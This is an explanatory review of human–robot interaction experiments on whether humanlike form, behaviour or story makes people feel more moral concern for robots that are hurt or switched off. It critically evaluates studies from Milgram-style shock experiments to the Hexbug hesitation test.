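# Do Humanlike Robots Draw More Moral Concern? The Experimental Evidence

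## What the experiments ask and how they measure it

Since the mid-2000s, some researchers in human–robot interaction, the study of how people deal with robots, have examined how people respond to harm done to robots. They have shown people videos of someone hurting a robot, asked them to strike robots or switch them off, and had them choose whether to sacrifice a robot to save somebody else. They want to know whether people feel moral concern for robots, and whether humanlike robots draw more of it. Moral concern here means feeling or judging that harm to a robot matters for the robot's own sake.

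Two events in 2015 brought the subject to wide public attention. One was the destruction of hitchBOT, a talking robot that Canadian researchers had built to hitchhike. It could not move by itself, so strangers had to carry it. *How do we feel when a robot dies?* (Fraser, Zeller and colleagues, 2019) describes a body about the size of a five-year-old child, with a plastic bin for a torso, foam pool noodles for limbs, rubber boots and a screen with an animated face. The robot crossed Canada unharmed in 2014. A twin set out across the United States in July 2015, but vandals wrecked it in Philadelphia two weeks later. Its makers posted a farewell in the robot's voice ("sometimes bad things happen to good robots"), and one of them, Frauke Zeller, told reporters that many children were "heartbroken", according to DW's *Hitchhiking robot wrecked in Philadelphia* (2015).

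Zeller later joined Fraser in counting the words in 63,632 tweets about the robot. The share of words associated with anger was 4.7 times as large after the robot was destroyed as before, and "murder" appeared 413 times. Not everyone grieved, and the tweets don't divide neatly by whether people saw hitchBOT as a person or an object. Some people mourned a good science experiment, while one called hitchBOT "he", gave him a personality, and wrote that he deserved to die.

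The other event came in February, when Boston Dynamics, then owned by Google, released a video of a four-legged robot called Spot. In the video, employees kick the 160-pound machine in the side to show how well it keeps its balance. Viewers objected. CNNMoney's *Google wants you to kick this robot puppy* (2015) quoted a Reddit user who knew that Spot was not sentient but still expected "a twinge of guilt after kicking it". The animal rights group PETA said that it would not lose sleep over the incident, but that most reasonable people find even the idea of such violence inappropriate.

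Neither robot looked much like a person. hitchBOT had a cartoon face, but it also had a name, a voice and a travel history that thousands of people had followed. Spot had the build and gait of a dog. So it is hard to tell from these episodes what people were responding to, and there was no hitchBOT without a face or name for comparison. An experiment can make that kind of comparison.

### Whether people care and whether they should

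These experiments test whether people care more about humanlike robots. Whether people ought to is a moral question, which can't be settled by counting how many viewers feel guilty. Hot Air's *Is it cruel to kick a robot dog?* (2015) quotes Noel Sharkey, a British professor of robotics, who told CNN that kicking a robot is unethical only if the robot could feel pain. Sharkey also said that people attribute more human qualities to a thing the more lifelike it is. The two statements are compatible, because every viewer of the Spot video could wince even if Spot felt nothing.

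Some philosophers do draw moral conclusions from people's responses. The oldest argument comes from Kant, who thought that animals had no moral claim of their own but that cruelty to them breeds "cruel habits", which people then turn on one another. Monash Lens' *Is it OK to kick a robot dog?* (2023) extends this argument to robots but doubts it, because researchers who look for the predicted spillover often don't find it. Experiments could test for spillover, but they would have to track how people later treat humans and animals. Quick (2022), in *Empathizing and Sympathizing With Robots*, argues more directly that to empathize with a robot is already to treat it as an "experiencing Other", which is then due some minimal moral consideration. An experiment could support the premise that people empathize with robots, but the step from there to what a robot is due is philosophical, and someone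 with Sharkey's view would reject it.

### Four senses of "humanlike"

The descriptive question is difficult in its own way because "humanlike" can mean at least four different things. Suppose a hospital has a robot that is a plain, waist-high cart for carrying linen.

- **Form.** The designers give the cart a head, a face and two arms. It does the same work in the same way.
- **Behaviour.** The cart stays a box on wheels, but it backs away when someone raises a hand to it and cries out when someone kicks it.
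- **Story.** Nothing about the machine changes. The staff tell visitors that its name is Martha, that it has worked there for six years and that it likes the children's ward best.
- **Ascribed feelings.** Visitors come to think that the cart can be frightened or can suffer.

Ascribed feelings differ in kind from the rest because they are in the visitor's mind, not in the cart or its description. A researcher can try to induce them, for instance by telling people that the cart has pain sensors, or can measure them after changing the form, the behaviour or the story. Ascribed feelings can therefore be a cause in one study and a result in another, which makes it especially confusing here to use the term "humanlike robots" loosely.

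Now suppose that people rate, from 1 to 7, how bad they feel when someone kicks the cart. The plain, silent cart averages 2, and a cart with a face that also cries out averages 5. The researcher can't attribute the three-point difference to humanlike form because the crying is a confound, a second difference between the conditions that could explain the result just as well. To separate the two effects, the researcher also needs to test a silent cart with a face and a faceless cart that cries out. If the silent cart with a face scores 2 and the faceless cart that cries out scores 5, the crying accounts for the whole difference. If both score 3.5, the face and the crying contribute equally. If both score 2, only the combination raises the rating. The original two averages are consistent with all three outcomes.

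Confounds can also be less obvious than a scream. A robot with a face and arms usually looks more expensive than a box, so people may be reacting to what it would cost to repair.

### Triangles, computers and old brains

An older experiment gives reason to suspect that form is not the only thing that affects how people respond to robots. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They made the shapes from cardboard and shifted them slightly between exposures. They showed the film to 34 undergraduate women and asked them only to write down what happened. One described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, though even she slipped and called the large triangle "he". The other 33 saw living beings, mostly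 people, and 19 of them wrote a connected story, typically about two men and a girl. Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 to treat the shapes as persons, and 35 of these described the large triangle with words such as "aggressive", "mean" or "bully".

These shapes have no face or limbs, so whatever the viewers picked up came from movement, which is behaviour without humanlike form. Varrier and Finn (2026) call the observation highly robust. It shows anthropomorphism, the attribution of human characteristics, especially mental ones, to something that is not human. Heider and Simmel did not ask whether anyone felt sorry for the small triangle, so the observation does not show moral concern.

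Half a century later, Reeves and Nass (1996) argued in *The Media Equation* that people respond to computers, television and other media much as they respond to real people and places. They reasoned that for nearly all of human history anything that acted socially was a person, so the brain evolved automatic social responses, and modern media trigger them. People can override these responses by thinking, but that takes effort and is hard to keep up. Reeves and Nass did not call this anthropomorphism, because they took the word to mean a mistaken belief, and their participants knew that computers have no feelings.

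In their model experiment, Nass and colleagues tested whether people are polite to computers. People tend to judge someone's performance more kindly when that person asks them about it than when a third party does. Students took a lesson and a test on a computer, which then praised its own teaching. Some rated its performance on that same computer and others on an identical one in another room. Those who used the same computer gave higher ratings, averaging 5.6 against 4.5.

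That result rested on ten students in each condition, and it has not held up well. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people and found an average of 5.7 in both conditions. (CASA, short for "computers are social actors", is the research programme behind the media equation.) Heyselaar suspects that the original effect depended on novelty, since few people in the early 1990s had encountered a computer that behaved socially. Heyselaar also suggests that people now assume all computers are connected, and so may have been polite to both machines. The failed replication is evidence against the claim that the response is automatic and unaffected by experience, though a single failure does not refute the whole thesis. If novelty matters for desktop computers, it may well matter for robots, and *One size fits all?* (2026),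 a paper on measuring considerate behaviour towards robots, urges care with older findings for this reason.

Reeves and Nass's media equation holds that even crude media are close enough to real life to set off social responses. A later summary by Horstmann and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants...*, names interactivity, language and filling a traditionally human role as sufficient cues, but not a face or a body. On a strict reading, people should respond socially to both hitchBOT and a talking box, and a more human shape need not add much.

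### Mind perception

Another line of research starts from mind perception, which is how much mind people attribute to something, whether or not they are right. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) asked people online to compare thirteen characters two at a time, including a baby, a dog, a frog, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dead woman, God and a robot called Kismet. Each survey asked which of the two had more of one mental capacity, such as feeling pain or remembering things. The surveys covered 18 capacities, and the analysis used 2,399 completed surveys.

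The researchers then ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that finds capacities whose ratings rise and fall together. The ratings fell along two dimensions. Hunger, fear and pain were tied most closely to the first, which they named experience, the capacity to feel. Self-control, morality and memory were tied most closely to the second, agency, the capacity to plan and act. An entity can rate high on one and low on the other. Respondents gave God, for example, a great deal of agency but little experience. Reviewing this work in *I saw it on YouTube!*, Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel (2020) note that robots tend to fall further short of humans on experience than on agency.

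Gray and colleagues also asked two questions about morality. The first was which character it would be more painful to harm, and the answers correlated strongly with experience (0.85, where 1 is a perfect match) and only weakly with agency (0.26). The second was which character would more deserve punishment for causing a death, and those answers correlated strongly with agency (0.82) and weakly with experience (0.22). This fits an old distinction between moral agents, who can do wrong, and moral patients, who can suffer it. Blame presupposes that someone could have planned and chosen otherwise, while being a victim seems to require only that things can feel bad. This is why research on harm to robots focuses on experience. These studies measure moral patiency as a rating of how far participants regard something as able to be wronged and deserving of protection.

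The evidence is weaker than its influence might suggest. The correlations run across thirteen characters, only one of them a robot, and they do not show that people spare a thing because they see experience in it. *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it* makes this objection and adds that it is unclear what respondents took "harm" to mean for something that cannot feel pain. The description of Kismet, the robot, may also have contributed to the result. Respondents read about a "sociable" robot that returns "his own signals" to a human partner (text reproduced in Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007, *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception*), so the description already included some humanizing story.

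Psychologists also disagree on the number of dimensions. *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?* (Malle, 2019) found three dimensions across four studies that used a wider set of capacities. *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life* (2025) points out that a split between bodily feeling and more cognitive capacities keeps recurring under different names, so the disagreement matters less here.

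### What each measure can reveal

Concern is not something a researcher can observe directly, and each of the usual stand-ins for it can move for other reasons.

The easiest method is to ask people how they feel, and it is the only one that lets them say what the feeling is about. What it measures depends heavily on the wording. Quick complains that researchers use "empathy" for knowing what another feels, for sharing the feeling and for feeling sorry for the other, which Quick calls sympathy. One study measured empathy with the question "How sorry do you feel for the protagonist?" But a person can recognize that a robot's drooping head stands for sadness without caring. Trait empathy, a person's general tendency to empathize, is measured with a separate questionnaire, often to see whether more empathic people react more strongly. Self-reports can also overstate or understate people's feelings.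 People who have just watched someone beat a robot can guess what the researcher hopes to hear, and may say it. If Reeves and Nass are right, people will also sincerely deny social responses that they do have.

Bodily measures avoid some of these problems. Electrodes on the fingers register small changes in sweating, called the skin response, which people cannot easily fake. Heart rate can serve a similar purpose. These readings track arousal, or how stirred up a person is, which many psychologists treat as separate from valence, or whether the feeling is pleasant or unpleasant. A jump in skin response during a video of mistreatment, such as the videos of the toy dinosaur Pleo, could reflect pity, but disgust, surprise or nervous amusement would produce much the same reading. The movement in the video could also cause the jump. Reeves and Nass reported that moving pictures are physically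 arousing in themselves, especially when things seem to come towards the viewer, and a video of someone hurting a robot usually contains more movement than one of someone stroking it.

Researchers can use brain imaging to compare a person's response to a robot with the same person's response to a human in the same situation. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen and shows roughly where activity rises. Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity at the scalp and shows more precisely when it occurs. The inference from brain activity to feeling is weak, because a region that is active when people see someone in pain is generally active in other circumstances too. Similar activity for robots and humans therefore suggests, at best, that people feel similarly about both. A study may also fail to find a difference simply because it had too few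 participants.

Hesitation time, the delay before someone follows an instruction to hit a robot, has the advantage of measuring behavior. Kate Darling and colleagues measured it using small toy robots called Hexbugs. But people may hesitate because they feel for the robot, because they don't want to break the laboratory's property, or because they wonder whether the researcher is serious. The raw number of seconds is therefore hard to interpret. Comparing two groups given different descriptions of the same robot is more informative, since reluctance to break equipment should be about equal in both.

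Sacrifice dilemmas make people choose, typically between a robot and one or more humans. They show how people rank the two, and they can reveal that concern for a robot is real but small. A choice to be nice to a robot would not reveal this if it required no sacrifice. However, the choices are hypothetical, and a person might spare a robot because it is useful or expensive. When Gray and colleagues' survey asked which character people would save from destruction, the answers tracked both agency and experience, so a decision to save something does not by itself show that people see it as a potential victim.

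Ratings of wrongness come closest to moral judgment. Küster and colleagues had people rate a human's treatment of a robot from "definitely wrong" to "definitely right". But people can think it wrong to smash a robot for reasons other than concern for the robot itself, such as that it is someone's property or what the act reveals about the person who does it. Küster and colleagues therefore also measured moral patiency, by asking whether the robot should be treated with compassion and fairness and whether it deserves protection from harm. Someone who objects only to the property damage has less reason to agree that it does.

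Studies usually measure how much mind people attribute to a robot by asking them to agree or disagree with statements. In *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* (2024), one such statement is "George can experience fear", where George is the robot. A person's name suggests a backstory, which could raise every rating, but it should not by itself create a difference between groups that all read about George. The order of cause and effect is a harder problem, because harm can itself lead people to attribute more mind to a robot, which is called the harm-made mind effect. A high rating of mind also does not guarantee concern. Fraser and colleagues cite an analysis of 3,119 forum posts about AIBO, a robot dog, in which most users described the dogs as having some kind of mental state, but only 12% said the dogs had moral standing, such as a right not to be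 mistreated.

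## Watching a robot being hurt

In the best-known experiment in which people watch someone hurt a robot, Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2013, *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot*) showed people two one-minute videos of Pleo, a toy robot dinosaur shaped like a baby Camarasaurus. Pleo is about 50 centimetres long and can express pleasure or pain through sounds and movements. Each video consisted of five short scenes. In the "friendly" video, a person strokes Pleo. In the "torture" video, a person punches it and hits its head on a table.

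The experiment had a 2×2 design, varying how the robot was treated and whether participants were already familiar with it. Every participant watched both videos, so the researchers could compare each person's responses to cruelty and kindness. Some participants had spent ten minutes with a Pleo beforehand, while the rest had never seen one. Forty people took part, according to Phys.org's *Humans feel empathy for robots* (2013).

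The torture video raised people's arousal. Menne's thesis *Facing Social Robots* (2020), which reviews and adds to this work, reports that skin conductance rose but heart rate did not change. After the torture video, participants also reported more negative feelings and fewer positive ones, expressed concern for Pleo, and were more inclined to credit it with feelings. But everyone watched both videos, so participants could easily have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear.

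The ten minutes of acquaintance with the robot made no difference. That fits the idea that people respond to what they see on the screen and don't need to bond with the robot first. But ten minutes is a short time to form a bond, and a comparison between two groups drawn from 40 people would reveal only a large effect.

Pleo looks like an animal, so this study does not test humanlike form, though it is often cited in discussions of humanlike robots. It also had no less lifelike object for comparison, such as a toaster, which some viewers might also dislike seeing a person beat. We therefore can't tell how much of the response was due to Pleo's body, how much to its cries, and how much to the sight of someone wrecking a toy.

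Menne and Schwab (2018), in *Faces of Emotion*, repeated the experiment with 62 people and analyzed their expressions using the Facial Action Coding System, in which trained coders break an expression down into small muscle movements. Each participant saw only one of the two Pleo videos, which made the study's purpose harder to guess. People who watched the torture video lowered their brows more often, a movement common in anger and sadness. However, people in both groups pulled up the corners of their lips, as in a smile. Menne and Schwab concluded that this movement does not necessarily indicate pleasure. Some of those watching the torture may have been amused, embarrassed, or both. Still, the brow movements suggest that the feeling was unpleasant, which supports the questionnaires and which skin conductance cannot show.

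### A human, a robot and a green box

Neither of these studies shows how pity for a robot compares with pity for a person. In *Neural correlates of empathy towards robots*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Schulte and colleagues (2013) scanned 14 people with fMRI while they watched videos of someone treating a human, a robot or an inanimate object affectionately or violently. Bushwick, in *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots*, describes a person dressed in green, a small green robot and a green box, so the three were at least matched for colour.

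Watching violence towards the human and the robot produced similar activity in limbic structures, parts of the brain involved in emotion. The researchers took this to mean that the two provoke similar emotional reactions. But when they compared the abuse videos directly, they found more activity for the human. Menne locates the difference in the right putamen, a region associated with empathy and distress. Participants also rated the abuse of the human more negatively.

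The similarity is the weaker of these findings. Menne, summarizing a fuller report from 2014, notes that limbic activity appeared whether the videos showed a human, a robot or a box, and that the report contains nothing more about the box. If a box produces much the same activity as a person, that activity is poor evidence of empathy with the robot. The researchers allowed that the videos might have produced different patterns that were too faint to detect, which is quite possible with 14 people. The questionnaires give some support to the finding of a greater response to the human, but people's positive feelings were lowest after they had watched the abuse of the robot.

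### Different bodies, different films

In *Empathizing with robots*, which predates the Pleo studies, Riek, Rabinowitch and colleagues (2009) tested whether form matters by showing people robots of different shapes. In their web experiment, 120 people watched humans mistreat four robots and rated how sorry they felt for each. They felt sorrier for the more human-looking robots than for the mechanical-looking ones.

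But the clips came from fictional films, and as Menne points out, each robot suffered something different. A director who wants an audience to pity a humanlike robot may give it a sadder scene. So the ratings can't show how much of the effect came from the robot's looks and how much from what happened to it or the story around it.

To address this problem, Menne filmed new videos from a single script. In the abusive version, a person kicks and punches a robot and strangles it with a plastic bag and a cable. The robot was Pleo, Reeti or a Roomba vacuum cleaner. Reeti has a cartoonish, movable face but no arms or legs. Each of the 243 participants watched a friendly and an abusive video of one robot. For some participants, the robot was on and reacted to its treatment. Reeti grimaced and moaned, for example, while the Roomba drove about and made its usual noise. For others, the robot was off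 and did nothing. This comes close to the comparison needed in the linen cart case, in which a silent robot with a face is tested separately from one that cries out.

Both the robot's form and its behaviour affected how sad people felt after the abuse. Sadness averaged 6.68 for Pleo, 6.04 for Reeti and 4.29 for the Roomba. The difference between Pleo and Reeti could be due to chance, but both scored clearly higher than the Roomba. Sadness was also higher when the robots reacted (6.05) than when they were off (5.29). Menne found no sign that the differences between the robots depended on whether they were on, so people seem to feel some sadness for a robot that looks alive even if it lies still.

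The results give less support to the idea that the body has to look human. Participants judged the abuse video most harshly when the victim was Pleo, a small robot dinosaur (19.67 on a scale from 6 to 30), less harshly when it was Reeti, which has a humanlike face (17.25), and least harshly when it was the Roomba (14.11). On a broader measure of negative feelings, people who saw Reeti abused did not differ reliably from those who saw the Roomba abused. Among people who saw the robots switched off, negative feelings across the two videos were almost identical for Reeti and the Roomba (26.61 and 26.97) but higher for Pleo.

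Menne's script removes the biggest flaw in the film-clip study, but the robots still differ in more than how human they look. Pleo resembles a baby animal, and the Roomba is a household appliance. Reeti is humanlike only from the neck up, so a robot with a whole human body might have drawn more concern.

### Atlas and Spot

Küster and colleagues chose two robots with more in common. Atlas and Spot are both made by Boston Dynamics from similar materials and are obviously machines, but Atlas is built like a person and Spot like a dog. The researchers recruited 160 people online and showed each of them one YouTube video. In some videos, a person hurts Atlas or Spot, for instance by hitting it with a hockey stick, while the robot is trying to do something. In others, the robots demonstrate their abilities unharmed, and Spot opens a door. Another video shows a Roomba at work.

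People rated Atlas and Spot about equally deserving of compassion and protection when nobody harmed the robots, but rated Atlas more deserving when somebody did. Harm raised the rating for Atlas but made no reliable difference for Spot. This is the clearest evidence among the video studies that a human shape draws more moral concern, and it comes from ratings of the robot itself.

The judgments of wrongness point the same way, but the evidence is much weaker. On a seven-point scale, where lower means more wrong, people rated the treatment of Atlas 3.13 and the treatment of Spot 3.91, which is nearly neutral. The p-value for the difference was .048. A p-value is the probability of finding a gap at least this large if the choice of robot made no difference, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when the p-value is below .05. Once Küster and colleagues took participants' gender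 into account, it rose to .060. Only about 65 people answered this question, so a few different answers could have moved the p-value above or below .05.

Participants thought Atlas deserved more protection than Spot, but not because they saw more of a mind in it. They rated the unharmed Spot as more conscious than the unharmed Atlas, which Küster and colleagues attribute to the surprise of seeing a doglike machine open a door. The researchers suggest that a robot's behavior affects how much of a mind people see in it more than its appearance does, and that the protection people think a robot deserves may be partly independent of how conscious they think it is.

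People rated Spot as more conscious than Atlas only when the videos showed no harm, and they gave Atlas more protection only when the videos showed harm. Those who saw the robots being harmed rated the two about equally conscious. So people gave Atlas more protection without considering it more conscious, but there is no evidence here that they favoured a robot they considered less conscious. People also ascribed little feeling to either robot. On a scale from 1 to 7, their ratings of the capacity for pain averaged 1.50 for Atlas and 1.75 for Spot.

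Küster and colleagues used existing footage, which has the advantage that the robots' engineers had a real reason to shove them. But Atlas and Spot were doing different things when the humans interfered, which makes the reactions to them harder to compare. In a well-known Boston Dynamics video, a man knocks a box out of Atlas's hands, which looks a good deal like teasing.

### The uncanny valley

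If the uncanny valley hypothesis is right, a more human shape could sometimes reduce concern. The hypothesis, associated with the roboticist Masahiro Mori, is that people like robots more as they become more humanlike, up to a point just short of full likeness, where the robots start to provoke unease. One common explanation is that a humanlike body leads people to expect lifelike movement, and they are disturbed when it moves like a machine. If this unease weakens sympathy, people might care less about an almost-human robot than about a plainly mechanical one.

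Küster and colleagues found that people associated robots with slightly more discomfort after watching Spot (4.64 on a scale from 1 to 9) than after watching Atlas (4.22), and with clearly less after watching the Roomba (3.13). They had expected Atlas to cause the most discomfort. But Atlas does not look almost human, so this result is weak evidence about what happens near the bottom of the supposed uncanny valley.

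Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, directly tested whether uncanniness reduces concern. They randomly assigned 201 people to watch one of three videos, each about 35 seconds long, of people abusing a six-legged "spider" robot, a two-legged robot or a humanoid made by Unitree. Participants then rated the robot and their own emotions, while software analysed their expressions through their webcams.

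| Average | Spider | Two-legged | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived humanness | 2.01 | 2.52 | 2.76 |
| Self-reported anger | 3.04 | 4.19 | 4.12 |
| Self-reported guilt | 2.70 | 3.46 | 3.15 |
| Brief angry expressions | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

The two upright robots made people angrier than the spider did, and that difference is statistically solid. Yang and colleagues go further. Since the two-legged robot provoked the most angry faces, they argue that it fell into the uncanny valley and that this heightened the urge to protect it, an effect they call an "inverted uncanny valley".

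The paper's tables only partly support its argument. For the two-legged robot to fall in the uncanny valley, people would have to see it as less human than the humanoid, and they did not reliably do so. The paper also reports that people found the two-legged robot significantly eerier than both of the others. But its eeriness rating was 0.39 points higher than the humanoid's, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.85, so the data are compatible with no difference between the two. People did rate the two-legged robot as more "spine-tingling" than the humanoid (a difference of 0.67, with an interval from 0.25 to 1.09), which gives the claim of greater uncanniness some support.

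The guilt result has a similar problem. Only the two-legged robot made people feel significantly guiltier than the spider did, though the text reports this for both upright robots. For the humanoid, the difference was 0.45, with an interval from −0.13 to 1.04. The table marks this difference as not significant, and the reported standard error implies a p-value of about .13.

The software counted an average of 0.16 angry expressions per person, each lasting less than a second, or roughly 32 among 201 people. The spread is so wide that a few participants must have produced several each. So few expressions are weak evidence for an inverted valley.

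The more basic problem is that the three robots were abused in different ways. Someone broke the spider's legs off one at a time. People kicked and pushed the two-legged robot until it fell over, and hit, shoved and taunted the humanoid. Several viewers of the spider video thought it showed a test, and one called it "excellent training on how a robot can still function despite damage". Viewers of the two-legged robot spoke of bullying, which may be because the robot stood on two legs or because the abuse itself was more like bullying.

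*Whether We Care, How We Reason* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) almost certainly describes the same participants as the earlier paper, so its finding that the two upright robots provoked more anger than the spider is not a replication. Both papers report the same number of participants, the same average age (43.60), the same numbers of men and women (107 and 93), the same average anger and an identical test of perceived humanness. The later paper adds that the people abusing the two upright robots in the videos were laughing, so viewers may have been angry at the mockery.

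The 2026 paper adds a measure of moral outlook. The researchers divided participants by how strongly they put care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity. Participants who did this more strongly were more willing to be physically close to the robot they had seen, but outlook did not change the effect of the robot's type on anger. The paper's claim that moral outlook shapes how people reason about robots rests on participants' written answers. Some participants condemned the abusers without granting the robot any moral standing. One thought the treatment seemed cruel, "although it is still a machine, without feelings".

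### The same abuse for a human and a robot

Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, used footage of the same abuse inflicted on a man and on a robot. The footage came from a 2019 spoof by the effects studio Corridor Digital, in which men torment an Atlas robot until it turns on them. The studio had filmed a human actor in the robot's role, then replaced him with a computer-generated Atlas. It gave the researchers both versions.

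The researchers cut the footage into 14 clips of abuse, ranging from insults to a shooting, and two clips in which the victim fights back. Fifty-nine people saw a human victim and 68 saw a robot. After each clip, they rated the behaviour on a seven-point scale from "forbidden" to "required". The abuse averaged 2.40 when the victim was human and 2.53 when it was a robot. Both averages fall between "unacceptable" and "frowned upon", and the difference was not significant (p = .275).

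Bartneck and Keijsers conclude that people considered mistreating the robot as immoral as abusing the human. That is a little too strong, because these figures are compatible with people being up to a third of a point more lenient about robot abuse. The researchers also excluded 39 people who found the clips unrealistic or had seen them before. With everyone included, the gap widened to 2.41 against 2.61, and the p-value fell to .076. Even so, any difference is small for a comparison between shooting a man and shooting a robot.

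People might judge abuse of a robot and abuse of a human alike because they see the robot as humanlike, or because they object to the behaviour whoever the victim is. Bartneck and Keijsers prefer the first explanation because people found it more acceptable for the human to fight back (3.74) than for the robot to do so (2.99), although the blows were identical. If only the behaviour mattered, the researchers argue, these ratings should have matched too. But the difference also shows that people did not treat the robot as just another person. Someone who thinks it vicious to beat anything with a hockey stick, and frightening for a machine to attack people, could give the same ratings without seeing the robot as humanlike.

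In the brain-imaging study, people reacted more strongly to the abuse of a human. That study measured how viewers responded to what they saw, while Bartneck and Keijsers asked whether the act was acceptable. This difference helps to reconcile the results, since a viewer can feel much worse for the man than for Atlas and still condemn both attacks. Bartneck and Keijsers's result can't show that Atlas's human shape mattered, because nobody saw the same 14 clips with a differently shaped machine in its place.

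## Being asked to hurt a robot in the room

People watching a video cannot change what happens in it. In other experiments, researchers have put people in a room with a robot and told them to hurt it or switch it off. These experiments show what people do as well as what they report, but people in a laboratory tend to do what the researcher says.

In *Robot Abuse*, Bartneck, Chioke and colleagues (2005) modelled their study on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. Milgram had told people to give a learner increasingly strong electric shocks, without revealing that the learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. In Bartneck's version, 20 students and employees of the technical university in Eindhoven taught word combinations to a robot that could change its facial expression, shake its arms and talk. They had to shock it for every mistake, adding 15 volts each time. As the voltage rose,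 the robot moved more violently and its loudspeaker played lines such as "Please, please stop". If participants wanted to quit, the experimenter urged them up to three times to continue.

All 20 participants gave the robot the maximum shock of 450 volts. In the version of Milgram's experiment that Bartneck and colleagues copied, only 40% of people went that far, and the last shock averaged 315 volts. The researchers concluded that people are less concerned about abusing robots than about abusing humans, and that the media equation therefore has limits.

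That conclusion is probably right, but no one in the Eindhoven study shocked a human. The researchers instead compared their results with those Milgram had published three decades earlier. Because every participant went up to the highest voltage, the voltages can't distinguish people who felt nothing from people who felt awful and obeyed. The researchers report that participants showed compassion for the robot. They used only one robot, so the study can't show whether its appearance mattered, and they proposed varying the appearance as a next step.

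### Hammers and off switches

In *To kill a mockingbird robot* (Bartneck, Verbunt and colleagues, 2007), 25 design students each spent three minutes using a flashlight to steer a Crawling Microbug, a cheap toy that moves towards light. The "smart" version followed the light well, while the "stupid" version mostly missed it because one of its light sensors had been turned down. However the robot had performed, a computer then announced that it had not evolved enough intelligence, and the experimenter handed the student a hammer and told them to kill the robot.

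Students hit the stupid robot an average of 9.64 times and the smart one 3.36 times (p = .045). *Exploring the abuse of robots* (Bartneck and Hu, 2008) reports the same experiment again, so the experiment counts only once.

The number of hits is hard to interpret. Students had to keep hitting the robot until it stopped moving and its lights went out, so a high count could mean enthusiasm or a lot of timid taps. Bartneck and Hu also point out that someone who thought the robot was alive might kill it with one hard blow, out of mercy. The amount of damage didn't differ reliably between the two versions. Hesitation times might have helped, but the camera didn't record the sound needed to measure them.

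The group did measure hesitation when it had people switch a robot off, in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007). Participants spent eight minutes playing the code-breaking game Mastermind with an iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a movable face. The robot gave either good or bad advice and was either polite or pushy. The instructions warned that switching it off would erase its memory and personality forever. When the experimenter gave the order to switch it off, the iCat begged to stay on, and its speech slowed as the participant turned the dial.

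All 38 people in the analysis switched the iCat off. They took 34.5 seconds on average if it had been both clever and polite, compared with 11.8 seconds if it had been neither. Both qualities had a significant effect on the time taken, but only eight people met the clever, polite version, and their times varied widely. The timing also included the iCat's pleading, so some of the delay may have been people listening to it.

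The hammer study and the iCat study both varied how intelligently the robot behaved. The iCat study also varied how agreeably it behaved, but neither study varied the robot's looks.

Horstmann and colleagues (2018) went further by giving people a real choice. Eighty-five people, nearly all students, did two tasks with Nao, a small humanoid robot that either chatted about itself or talked only about the tasks. The experimenter then told them they could switch it off if they liked. For 43 of them, Nao objected and said it was scared. Thirteen of these people left it on, compared with one of the 42 who heard no objection. Eight of the 14 who left it on said they felt sorry for it, and six said they didn't want to act against its will.

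This is good evidence that a plea can change what people do. The hesitation times are harder to interpret. Among people who switched Nao off, the slowest were those who heard the objection after a businesslike conversation. They took 14.4 seconds, compared with 6.2 seconds for those who heard it after a friendly one, although people liked the friendly robot better. Horstmann and colleagues had predicted the reverse. They suggest that the emotional outburst surprised people because the robot had shown no feelings until then, and left them looking for an explanation. If so, the longest delays were due more to confusion than to affection for the robot.

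### Frank and the mallet

Hesitation is also the main measure in the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction* (2015). Darling, Nandy and Breazeal recruited 101 people through university mailing lists without telling them beforehand that they would have to hit anything.

Each participant first observed a Hexbug Nano, an insect-like toy, in a small enclosure. For some people it ran around, and for others it lay still. A third of the participants then read about "Frank", who was friendly but easily distracted, liked the colour red and had recently enjoyed playing with other bugs. Another third read an impersonal history in which "this object" had been moving around the lab for a few months, had got out of the building the week before and had behaved oddly ever since. The rest read nothing. The experimenter then brought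 out a mallet and told the participant to strike "Frank" or "the object".

Three story conditions and two movement conditions made six groups of 16 to 18 people. The researchers timed the delay between the end of the instruction and the blow. They recorded each refusal as a delay one second longer than the longest they had measured. Their statistical tests used only the order of the delays, so the choice of one second affected the averages but not the p-values.

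People hesitated for 3.53 seconds on average with no story, 5.44 seconds with the Frank story and 6.06 seconds with the impersonal one. Movement made no significant difference (4.84 seconds for moving robots and 5.13 for still ones). The story seems to have mattered mainly when the robot lay still:

| Average hesitation | Either story | No story |
|---|---|---|
| Moving robot | 5.05 s | 4.44 s |
| Still robot | 6.45 s | 2.58 s |

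The evidence for an overall effect of each story is weak. The p-values were just under .045 for Frank and .047 for the impersonal history, and both come from one-tailed tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction. Those tests are defensible because Darling and colleagues had predicted longer delays, but two-tailed tests would give values of about .09. The evidence for the contrast for still robots is much stronger (p < .004) and remains significant after correction for four comparisons.

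It is unclear why a story should matter less for a moving robot. Darling and colleagues suggest that some participants disliked insects and reacted badly to the scuttling, or that the toy's simple movements disappointed them after the description. They didn't report a test of whether the story's effect was reliably larger for still robots than for moving ones, so the difference in the table may be at least partly due to chance.

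The experiment doesn't show that a name and a personality make people more hesitant to hit a robot, though it is often cited for that. The text that called the robot an "object" made people hesitate at least as much as the one about Frank. That text wasn't entirely neutral, since it described something that escaped and then acted strangely. This sounds a little like an animal that has had a bad experience, but also like a faulty device that somebody might want to examine before anyone smashes it. No group read something dull about the toy, such as its battery specifications, so we can't rule out that reading anything at all about the Hexbug made people hesitate.

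### What people are thinking when they hesitate

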